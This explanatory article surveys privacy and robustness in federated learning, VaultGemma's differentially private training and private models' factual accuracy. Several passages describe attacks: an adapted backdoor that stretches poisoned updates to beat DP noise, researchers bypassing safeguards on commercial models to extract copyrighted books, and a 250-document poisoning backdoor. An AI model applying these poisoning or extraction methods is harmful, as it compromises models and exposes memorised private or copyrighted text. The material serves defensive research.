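Here ε is the privacy budget, d is the number of values in the average (or parameters in a model), and n is the number of participants. G² measures how much the honest participants' data differ from one another. "Of order" means the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

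The term d/(ε²n) is the error that privacy adds when every participant is honest. The derivation starts from the case where every participant holds a copy of the same dataset. Their n private answers then combine into a single answer whose privacy budget has grown to about ε√n. Applying a known limit on how accurate a private average can be gives the term.

The term ηG² is the error that remains when a system resists attackers but adds no privacy protection. Attackers can pose as honest participants with unusual data, and the server cannot tell the difference. The more the honest data vary, the more damage attackers can do unnoticed.

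The remaining term, η/ε², appears only when an algorithm must be both private and robust. Suppose Ana's m records are real and the other participants are invented, with f of them holding only the value −1 and the rest holding only +1. A robust algorithm must be accurate for every group of n − f participants that might be the honest ones, and some of these groups include Ana. Its output must therefore stay fairly close to her own average. Its squared error as an estimate of that average is at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the error the algorithm is allowed overall.

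However, privacy limits how closely the output can follow Ana's records. Any private estimate of an average of m records has a squared error of at least order 1/(ε²m²). The algorithm's overall error must be at least (f + 1)/(n − f) times this amount, or roughly η/(ε²m²) when the hostile share is small. This bound grows with the number of attackers because an algorithm that must tolerate more of them has to follow each possible honest participant more closely.

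The table below works out the short formula for d = 100 and G² = 1, with every hidden constant set to 1.

| Setting | Privacy and robustness together, η/ε² | Privacy alone, d/(ε²n) | Robustness alone, ηG² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.05, n = 10,000, ε = 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| The same with ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| The same with ε = 1 and n = 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
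| The same with ε = 1 and η = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Only the ratios between these figures are meaningful, because the true constants are unknown. Halving ε multiplies both terms that contain it by four, and the total rises about 2.6 times. Google could use larger rounds to improve privacy because its server adds the noise once, to the sum. Under local DP, having a hundred times as many participants nearly eliminates the term for privacy alone but doesn't reduce the joint term unless the hostile share falls.

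The short formula is also less firmly established than the long one. It comes from the later position paper by Allouah and colleagues, which paraphrases the theorem for local DP. The original theorem has conditions that no value of δ can meet when each participant holds only one record. With 10,000 such participants, another condition would cap ε at about 0.002, so the table's values of 1 and 0.5 are far outside the proven range.

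These conditions matter less than they may seem to. The cap on ε is needed only for the error term that comes from privacy alone, and the proof of the joint term works for any ε below 1. According to the 2023 paper, another proof technique would remove the conditions but give a slightly weaker bound. Earlier results on a narrower problem, in which each participant holds one record and answers one query, give comparable limits. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how the error grows with η and ε, but not to the error of a particular system.

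### Two rules that approach the bound

The 2023 paper also presents an algorithm whose error matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor for well-behaved (smooth and strongly convex) training problems. Each participant clips its update, adds Gaussian noise and sends a running average of its recent noisy updates. The server combines these averages with a new rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which meets the stricter standard of robustness. In the researchers' analysis, using a median instead of SMEA would multiply the joint term by d. With d = 100, the 0.05 in the first row of the table would become 5.

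SMEA goes through every group of n − f participants, measures how much their updates vary along the most spread-out direction, and averages the updates from the group with the smallest spread. Given the ten numbers without noise, it drops the 40 and returns exactly 10. Given the noisy ones, it drops the −24, which came from an honest participant, and returns 17.1, which is worse than the mean. SMEA's advantage comes from updates having many dimensions, while each update in this example is a single number.

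The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attackers. With 7 participants and 3 attackers there are 35 groups, but with 100 participants and 10 attackers there are about 17 trillion. The experiments were therefore small. Seven participants, three of them hostile, trained a tiny model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters, on a public phishing dataset. The attackers used four known methods, such as reversing their updates or training on swapped labels. The model's accuracy was around 80% at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% at ε = 0.19. These values of ε are strong privacy guarantees for each record.

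*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes the covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF), which avoids going through all the groups. The server starts by giving every update a weight of 1. At each step, it finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most and reduces each update's weight according to its distance from the average in that direction, so that the furthest drops to zero. The server stops when the weights add up to less than n − 2f and returns the weighted average that had the smallest spread. Since every step removes at least one update, the filter needs at most 2f steps.

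CAF's computation is proportional to d³ only in the basic version, which builds a table with d² entries. For the CAF team's own network of 431,080 parameters, that table would have about 186 billion entries. The 2025 paper also gives a version that approximates the direction without building the table, and its computation grows only slightly faster than d. The team used this version in its experiments, so the d³ figure in its position paper, which would rule out large models, overstates the obstacle.

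An experiment compared CAF with older rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants and five hostile ones trained a 431,080-parameter network with ε = 13.7 per record, and a trusted server added the noise. When the attackers trained on swapped labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, nearly the same as training without attackers. Among the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median, the best result was just above 50%. When the attackers reversed their updates instead, CAF's accuracy fell to nearly 80%, still the highest of the rules tested.

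### Keeping the average, or encrypting the comparison

CAF, SMEA and medians compare participants' updates with one another. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) instead keeps the average and limits how far any participant can shift it. It avoids the median because changing one record can move a median a long way, so a private median may need a lot of noise. Changing one record has a smaller effect on an average of clipped values, and that effect is easier to bound.

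The server in DP-BREM starts from the previous round's result and clips each participant's value to within a set distance of it. If the previous result was 10 and the limit is 5, the hostile 40 counts as 15 and the new average is 10.5. No participant can move the average by more than 0.5 in one round, but an attacker could still push it a little every round. To make such a push easier to detect, DP-BREM has each participant send a running average of its own updates. If each new update has a weight of 10%, independent random variation shrinks to about a quarter of its size, while a steady push in one direction keeps its full size.

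DP-BREM adds noise once, to the sum. If 100 participants each added the same amount independently, the noise in the sum would be ten times as large. The basic version requires trusting the server with every update. A second version, DP-BREM+, removes that requirement by having the participants generate the noise jointly, and uses a form of secure aggregation that verifies their inputs. Gboard doesn't verify inputs this way, but DP-BREM+ is meant for groups of organisations, usually fewer than a hundred, not for millions of phones. In tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Gu and colleagues found their methods more accurate than the alternatives at the same level of privacy. Allouah and colleagues object that the cryptographic proofs DP-BREM+ needs are computationally heavy.

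Homomorphic encryption lets the server apply a robust rule without seeing the updates. In *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023), participants encrypt their updates, the server computes a trimmed mean on the encrypted values, and the participants decrypt the result. The lower bound does not apply, because encryption replaces the noise that would otherwise protect each update from the server. But SABLE adds no noise to the result, so the finished model can still reveal training data.

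Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Homomorphic encryption supports addition and multiplication, so a server can average encrypted updates quickly. Earlier work did this for models with 500,000 parameters, adding less than 1% to training time. A trimmed mean is slower because it requires sorting, and each comparison takes many additions and multiplications. Choffrut and colleagues reduce the computation by packing many parameters into each encrypted message and representing numbers with few digits. The server can also use only a random subset of the participants in each round, which makes the computation up to nine times as fast.

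The system was limited to 15 participants, of whom fewer than half could be hostile, and was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under several attacks matched that of the same method without encryption. The attackers could send false updates but otherwise followed the protocol. Because of the encryption, the server can limit an attack without identifying the attacker, so the operator may not know whom to exclude next time.

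### Is there a three-way limit?

In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues argue more broadly that no machine-learning system can be robust, private and efficient at once under worst-case assumptions. In the worst case, fully malicious participants all collude, and the system uses local differential privacy with no trusted intermediary. Efficiency includes computation, communication and the amount of data needed for a given accuracy.

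The paper groups real applications by whether they give up privacy, robustness or efficiency. Hospitals training a diagnostic model together choose privacy and efficiency but remain exposed to poisoning, while fleets of self-driving cars choose robustness and efficiency, giving up privacy. The paper recommends that developers state these choices openly and report results for all three goals together.

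The theorem supports only part of this claim. It proves that combining privacy and robustness requires more data or reduces accuracy, but it does not address how long the computation must take. On that point, the position paper argues that existing methods are slow and that researchers have tested them only on small problems. In 2025, CAF removed the exponential computation that SMEA required, which might have seemed a fundamental barrier two years earlier. Better algorithms may therefore allow robust and private training to run with little computation, even though they cannot remove the loss of accuracy.

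The paper also describes the worst case as often too pessimistic. It recommends weaker assumptions where they are realistic, and these can make a large difference.

### What some trust can buy

With a trusted server, participants send their updates without noise, and the server applies a robust rule before adding noise to the result. In the example of the ten numbers, the server would take the median of the noiseless values, 10, and then add noise, so the noise could not hide the outlier. The error due to privacy alone also falls from order d/(ε²n) to order d/(ε²n²), which makes it 10,000 times smaller for 10,000 participants. The 2023 lower-bound paper cites work showing that privacy and robustness help each other in this setting. Both require that no single record has much influence on the result.

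Less trust is needed with a shuffler, an intermediary that removes the senders' names and shuffles the messages before passing them on. Ana's number is harder to link to her when it is one of thousands of anonymous numbers, so she can add less noise for the same protection. This can bring accuracy close to that of a trusted server. However, someone has to run the shuffler honestly, and Allouah and colleagues (2025) note that such schemes often lack robustness or require heavy computation.

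The proposed method, CafCor, relies on shared randomness. Before training, each pair of participants secretly agrees on a seed for generating noise that cancels out between them, like the pairwise masks in secure aggregation. Each participant also adds a little independent noise. The server sees every noisy update and combines them with CAF. The noise hides individual updates well, but most of it cancels out in the average.

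The resulting guarantee depends on which participants share their secrets with the server. If hostile participants hand over their seeds, the server can subtract the noise they share with Ana, but not the noise she shares with honest participants. In theory, the main term in the error is of order (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), compared with d/(n²ε²) for a trusted server and d/(nε²) for local DP. With 100 participants, 5 of them hostile, these terms are in the ratio 6 to 1 to 100. If hostile participants make up a fixed share η of the total, the advantage over local DP levels off at a factor of about 1/η as the number of participants grows, which is 20 for a share of 5%. The error also includes a term of order f/(nε²), which matches the lower bound's term for the combined effect of privacy and hostile participants, but the term that depends on d is larger when the model has more parameters than there are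 participants.

The researchers tested CafCor with 100 participants, using the 431,080-parameter network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The attackers sent the honest participants' average with a slight shift designed to look like normal variation. With 5 attackers who kept their seeds secret, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers shared their seeds with the server, accuracy fell by 8% on MNIST and hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. The losses were larger with 10 attackers. Ordinary training under local DP struggled to exceed 30% accuracy even without attackers.

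The privacy budgets in this test were very large (ε between 26.4 and 39.6), though they covered each participant's entire dataset. At ε = 26.4, one participant's data could in principle make some output about 290 billion times as likely. The CafCor test used a much larger model than the SMEA experiment but provided hardly any formal privacy. The comparison between trust assumptions is still informative because all the methods had the same budget.

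### When noise stops an attack

The lower bound describes the best possible algorithm against the worst possible attack. Real attacks can be much weaker, and privacy noise sometimes stops them. In *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Qi, Wang and Huang (2024) tested the backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues on image recognition, using datasets that included FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 100 participants, 15% of them hostile.

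| Dataset | Backdoor success without DP | Backdoor success with DP | Success of an attack adapted to DP | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 14.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 3.1% | 98.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 16.8% | 100% | 68.4% | 45.1% | 10.0% |

Clipping and noise mostly stopped the original attack. The adapted attack exploits the noise, which makes honest updates much longer. The attacker stretches each poisoned update to the same length without adding noise, so it consists entirely of the attacker's signal. The honest updates are mostly noise, which tends to cancel out.

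The adapted attack had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10, but the model's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes, so anyone testing the model would notice. On MNIST, the model still worked fairly well, so a backdoor could go unnoticed.

Qi and colleagues found that older robust rules often fail here because they discard noisy honest updates and keep clean poisoned ones. In their own defence, the server averages all the values in each update and rejects the update if the result is too large. Random noise nearly cancels out in this average, while a stretched poisoned update tends to leave a larger value. The defence worked on all three datasets, but an attacker who knows the test could try to balance the positive and negative values in a poisoned update, so the defence lacks the kind of guarantee that CAF offers.

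### Performance on new data

The 2023 bound concerns how well a model fits its training data. Users care about how it performs on new data, and the gap between the two is called generalisation error. Noise often reduces this gap because it keeps a model from depending too much on individual records. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that when some participants are hostile, adding noise first widens the gap and then, beyond a threshold, narrows it.

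The explanation involves membership inference. The attackers in this threat model can see everything that honest participants send. If the noise is weak, they can tell whether Ana's record is in the training data and send different false updates depending on the answer, which makes the finished model depend heavily on her record. Within this range, more noise makes the false updates harder to detect, so the gap grows. Once the noise is strong enough to prevent membership inference, the attackers no longer know which false updates to send, and adding noise has its usual benefit again.

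Two limits apply to how much the model's loss can change when one record changes. The first holds for every private algorithm and is at most e^ε − 1 + δ times the largest possible loss. This multiplier is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, which is a useful limit, but 1.72 at ε = 1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot change by more than its maximum. The second is specific to robust training and grows in proportion to the noise. Boudou and colleagues proved that this growth occurs in some training problems when privacy is weak and the server uses SMEA, so it is not just the result of a loose calculation. In their experiments, the change in loss also rose and then fell as noise increased.

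The 2023 bound still applies to strong privacy, even if privacy narrows the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The error on new data is the training error plus this gap, and the noise still increases the training error. A model that has learned nothing, for example, has no gap because it performs equally badly on old and new data.

### A private median for a million participants

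*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of the same name that uses no central server. It computes an approximate median by counting how many participants have a number no greater than p, for a series of values of p. Each participant adds either 0 or 1 to each count, so an attacker can change a count by at most one, however extreme their number.

If no noise is added and everyone knows that the same ten numbers lie between −64 and 64, repeatedly halving that range narrows down the median. The first question uses p = 0. Nobody has a number that low, so the median must be higher. At p = 32 the count is 9, more than half, so the median is at most 32. Continuing with p = 16, 8, 12, 10 and 9 shows that the median lies above 9 and no higher than 10. Seven questions are enough, and the hostile 40 has no more effect than a 13 would have.

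Participants keep their answers secret by splitting them into shares, as the phones did with their keys in secure aggregation. Small committees of participants add up the shares, add noise to the total and pass it up a tree of other committees. Only the noisy totals become public. Because the committees add noise to the total rather than to each participant's number, the noise cannot hide an outlier among those numbers.

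The noise matters less as the group grows. For seven questions and a budget of ρ = 0.5 (the measure Google used for Gboard), it has a standard deviation of about 2.6 people, which is large for a group of ten but negligible for a million. However, a model needs such a search for every parameter. If one budget of 0.5 had to cover 100,000 parameters, the noise would rise to about 840 people per count, which is less than 0.1% of a million participants but about 8% of 10,000. Repeating the process over many training rounds would increase the noise further.

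Touat and colleagues tested Giskard on four datasets and with networks of up to a million participants. It was about as robust as established rules, and the busiest participant sent and received nearly a thousand times less data than under the closest competing protocol. The reduction comes from the committees, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants. In older designs, some participants had to communicate with everyone.

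Giskard avoids the lower bound for local DP by relying on most participants being honest. It requires that fewer than a quarter be hostile, whereas SMEA and CAF tolerate just under half. Its proof also assumes that the attacker chooses whom to control before the protocol starts. A random draw then assigns participants to committees, so hostile participants are very unlikely to dominate any of them. The proof does not cover an attacker who waits for the draw and then bribes or hacks the members of one committee.

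## VaultGemma, a language model trained with a privacy guarantee

Federated learning protects people whose data stay on their own machines, but large language models mostly learn from text that one company has already collected. The main risk is memorisation, where the finished model can reproduce passages of its training data. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with about a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy (DP) from the first step to limit this risk. Google tested it and found no memorised text. However, it performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and it gets more facts wrong than ordinary models of a similar size.

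### Commercial models that reproduce books

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 to see how much of a book they would reproduce. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
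|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The measure counts only long runs of nearly identical text, so chance matches do not inflate it. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly picked books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised in another model. The researchers notified the four companies in September, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems in December.

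All four models now have successors, but the results show a general weakness of refusals and output filters. These safeguards block memorised text without removing it from the model, so anyone who bypasses them can retrieve it. A model can memorise private text in the same way as a published novel.

### One step of private training

Differential privacy (DP) limits what the model learns during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how the error would change with each parameter. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

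DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient g_i for each of the B examples in the batch. It then clips the gradients, adds them up, adds noise and averages, much as Google does with Gboard's updates, but to protect a piece of text instead of a phone:

noisy gradient = (1/B) · (Σ_i clip(g_i) + z · C · noise)

Here C is the clipping limit and z sets the strength of the noise, which is a separate random number for each parameter, with a standard deviation of 1 before scaling.

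Suppose a model has two parameters and the batch contains two sequences of text. The clipping limit is 1, and z is 0.614, the value in VaultGemma's technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of sequence 1 (length 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient of sequence 2 (length 0.5) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sequence 1 after clipping to length 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
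| Sequence 2, already short enough | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sum of the clipped gradients | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random noise | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Noisy sum | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Noisy sum divided by 2 | 0.7 | −0.15 |

With a step size of 0.1, the two parameters change by −0.07 and +0.015. Ordinary training would have averaged the original gradients to 1.65 and 1.8, changing the parameters by −0.165 and −0.18, so the noise moved the second parameter in the wrong direction. But removing either sequence changes the clipped sum by a vector of length at most 1, and noise of this size can partly hide that change.

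Each step still reveals a little about the sequences in its batch, and VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps. Selecting sequences at random keeps the total loss of privacy small, because an observer cannot know which steps used a given sequence. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch, so training used it about four times on average. Google can select text at random on its own servers, which it could not do with Gboard's phones.

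A program called a privacy accountant calculates the combined effect of all the steps. Developers usually choose ε and δ first and use the accountant to find how much noise they need.

### Large batches and small models

A larger batch leaves less noise in the average, as with Gboard's larger rounds. In the example, dividing by the batch size of two leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.31 per parameter. Dividing by VaultGemma's batch size of about 518,000 sequences reduces it to about 0.0000012.

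Even this tiny amount matters, because each of the billion parameters gets its own noise. As one vector, the noise has a length of about 0.04, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. With batches of 1,000 sequences and the same z, the noise would have a length of about 19, far longer than the averaged gradient. A smaller batch also lowers each sequence's chance of selection, which would allow a slightly smaller z, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

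Larger batches use computing power that could have gone into a larger model or more steps. The standard estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is

operations = 6 · M · B · S · T

where M is the number of parameters, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how best to divide a fixed number of operations. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with 18 levels of noise and recorded how the error fell. An accountant can calculate the noise that any combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and steps requires, so the researchers could also predict the error for combinations they had not run.

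They found that private training works best with much smaller models and far more text per parameter than ordinary training. With 10²² training operations, the best model size is about 100 million parameters with differential privacy and 10 billion without it. The usual recommendation for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically works well with 1,000 to 100,000.

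With 10¹⁹ operations, for example, developers could train a model of 335 million parameters for 7,500 steps on batches of 1,295 sequences, or a model of 4.5 million parameters for 2,500 steps on batches of 283,061. The first setting is close to the usual recommendation, but it gave very poor results at most privacy levels. McKenna and colleagues used their scaling law to choose how to divide computing among model size, steps and batch size, and compared the result with these two settings and one in between. Their division matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computing.

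More computing eventually stops reducing the model's error, and developers then need more data or a weaker privacy guarantee. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the error levels off at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Few organisations could meet the requirements for training a billion-parameter model optimally, which the researchers estimate could be data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

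VaultGemma follows the same pattern. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or 53,000 per parameter. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computing would suit an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches. The original experiments used BERT models, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, so it was uncertain how well their results would apply to VaultGemma. A refined version of the scaling law predicted VaultGemma's final error to within 1%.

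### VaultGemma's guarantee and performance

Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own chips, using the same mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles that it used for its ordinary Gemma 2 models. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a random ten-digit phone number appears in only one sequence. A model that never saw that sequence would have about a one in ten billion chance of guessing the number from a given prompt. If the model trained on the sequence, the guarantee limits the chance to at most e² (about 7.4) times that, plus δ, or about 8.5 in ten billion. An attacker therefore has almost no chance of extracting a secret that appears only once. The guarantee protects less well against membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a sequence was in the training data. An attacker who wrongly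 flags 1% of the sequences that weren't in the data could correctly flag up to 7.4% of those that were.

VaultGemma's δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, while the usual advice is to set it well below that. A δ this large is less worrying here than it would be for a procedure that occasionally prints whole records, because protection from Gaussian noise weakens gradually instead of failing all at once.

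The next table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores, in percent, with those of two ordinary models, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
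| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 scores higher than VaultGemma on every benchmark, with the largest gap in general knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma does little better than guessing among four answers. It beats GPT-2 on three benchmarks and loses on three, although GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is even higher than Gemma 3's, which looks inconsistent with its other results. Google describes VaultGemma's lag as roughly five years of progress. This understates how much privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma's training used enough computing power to train a much larger model without the privacy guarantee.

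To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. An answer counted as approximate memorisation if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some text, although newer ones reproduced less. VaultGemma reproduced none. Differential privacy (DP) is the likely reason, since VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. The DP guarantee also limits every other method of extracting text, not just the one tested here.

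### Facts that appear in many documents

The guarantee covers each training sequence separately. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

This is how a private model can learn that Paris is the capital of France. But DP does not distinguish public knowledge from gossip. If a newspaper reports Ana's diagnosis and forty websites copy the story, VaultGemma may learn the diagnosis in the same way.

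Google also repeated some documents on purpose to draw more often on sources it considered better. It could use the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so the combined privacy budget could reach ε = 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. Long documents raise a similar problem, since a medical history of 5,000 tokens takes up about five sequences, each of which may mention the same illness.

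The web probably contains many copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, so a per-sequence guarantee would not by itself rule out the extraction that Ahmed and colleagues demonstrated. It would better protect a private letter that appears online once.

Gboard's guarantee covers everything one phone contributes. Sinha and McKenna prefer a guarantee per user to one per sequence when developers know which user each piece of data came from. Developers often cannot tell from a web page who wrote it, and even a guarantee per author would not protect Ana from what other people write about her.

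### Privacy and false statements

A privately trained model that cannot learn rare facts might also make more false claims, or hallucinations. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by continuing its training on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. GPT-J's original training data contain nothing written after 2020, but these articles included 231 newer ones on science and 124 on AI, many about recent products. The researchers made one version without DP, one with ε = 16 and one with ε = 8. They also compared VaultGemma with ordinary models that they did not fine-tune.

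Each model received only an article's title and had to write the article. FactScore, an automatic tool, split the model's text into individual claims, and a language model checked each claim against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supported. The last column of the table covers 250 older articles, which were in GPT-J's original training data but not in its fine-tuning data.

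| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
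| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

Fine-tuning with DP reduced accuracy on the new articles by 2.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These differences were statistically significant, except for ε = 16 on AI articles in the topic-by-topic comparison. DP made almost no difference on older articles, so private fine-tuning did not seem to damage what GPT-J already knew.

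The gap was larger for VaultGemma, which scored 4.6 to 10.9 points below Gemma 3. On science articles that were probably in its training data, VaultGemma only matched GPT-2 XL, a model older than the articles.

FactScore's judgements often differed from people's, so five graduate students also checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. On the topics where both versions of GPT-J had scored at least 50%, the students rated 51% of the ordinary version's claims as true, compared with 43% for the version with ε = 16. On the other topics, they rated about the same share of each version's claims as true (18% and 17%), but the source articles supported fewer of the private version's claims.

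Ramesh and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When the private versions of GPT-J predict the next token, they spread probability over more candidates and so have more chances to pick a wrong one. The most likely candidates were largely the same as in the ordinary version on familiar topics, but differed more on new ones. For example, the ordinary version correctly described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google, as a model but got its purpose wrong, while both private versions described it as a video game.

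The paper's counts suggest that private training mainly reduced the number of true statements, although the paper concludes that private models actively produce false content instead of just leaving out what they failed to learn. On AI topics, after similar claims were grouped, GPT-J made 1,992 unsupported claims without DP and 2,011 with ε = 8, while supported claims fell from 1,198 to 1,019. On science topics, both counts fell. Readers are still worse off, because the private versions wrote nearly as much and a larger share of it was false.

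The ordinary and private versions of GPT-J also differed in batch size, not just noise. The ordinary version trained on batches of 8 sequences and the private versions on batches of 4,096, so the ordinary version took several hundred times as many steps. DP training needs large batches in practice, but without a noise-free version trained on equally large batches, it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the noise. VaultGemma has no exact ordinary counterpart either. Gemma 3 has the same number of parameters but different training data, while Gemma 2 has the same data but twice as many parameters.

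The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and with ε = 13 or less it learned none.

These thresholds probably do not apply to VaultGemma. The invented facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, while each of VaultGemma's batches spread the noise over half a million sequences. VaultGemma also answered more trivia questions than an ordinary GPT-2, despite its much stricter ε of 2.

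The study did not test models trained to express uncertainty or decline to answer, and such models might make fewer false claims. The results still matter for safety. A hospital that uses DP to keep a model from leaking patient records might end up with one that makes more mistakes in discharge summaries. Standard tests could miss these mistakes. The private versions of GPT-J wrote less accurate text, but it often had lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and lower perplexity usually counts as better.

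### Cheaper ways to protect training data

As of October 2026, VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with DP. Google's documentation page for the model, *vaultgemma 1b*, claims only that it was the largest at the time of release. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its example of private training from scratch is VaultGemma.

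Deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training, needs far less computing than DP and reduces the repetition that weakens a per-sequence guarantee. But it does not limit what a model learns from the copy that remains, and it can miss different descriptions of the same event. Memorisation declined across ordinary Gemma models, which shows that other changes to training can also reduce it without DP, although it did not fall to zero in any of those models.

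Private fine-tuning starts with an ordinary model and applies differential privacy only to the sensitive data added later. Each private version of GPT-J took about 24 hours to fine-tune on a single graphics processor. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to a model that completes programmers' code. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presents a similar process for Gemma models and considers only attacks that try to extract the fine-tuning data.

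That may be enough for a hospital concerned only about its own records, but it does not protect people whose data were in the original training set. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because fine-tuning does not erase what the model has already memorised.

Choosing public training data carefully can improve private fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing how much of each of 16 public sources to use before fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter model on private emails. At ε = 1, the method reduced perplexity by about 13% compared with using the sources equally. This does not show that the model became more accurate about facts, since accuracy can fall even when perplexity improves.

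Developers who need to protect both datasets can fine-tune VaultGemma itself with DP, but they then start from a weaker model.

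## How a few hundred poisoned documents affect a model, and whether privacy training helps

Language models learn from web pages that anyone can write, so an attacker can poison a model without breaking into anything. In October 2025, an experiment showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Differential privacy (DP) limits what a model can learn from any one record, so it helps against small numbers of poisoned records. But its formal guarantee is too weak to cover 250 of them at the privacy budgets developers use.

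### The experiment with 250 documents

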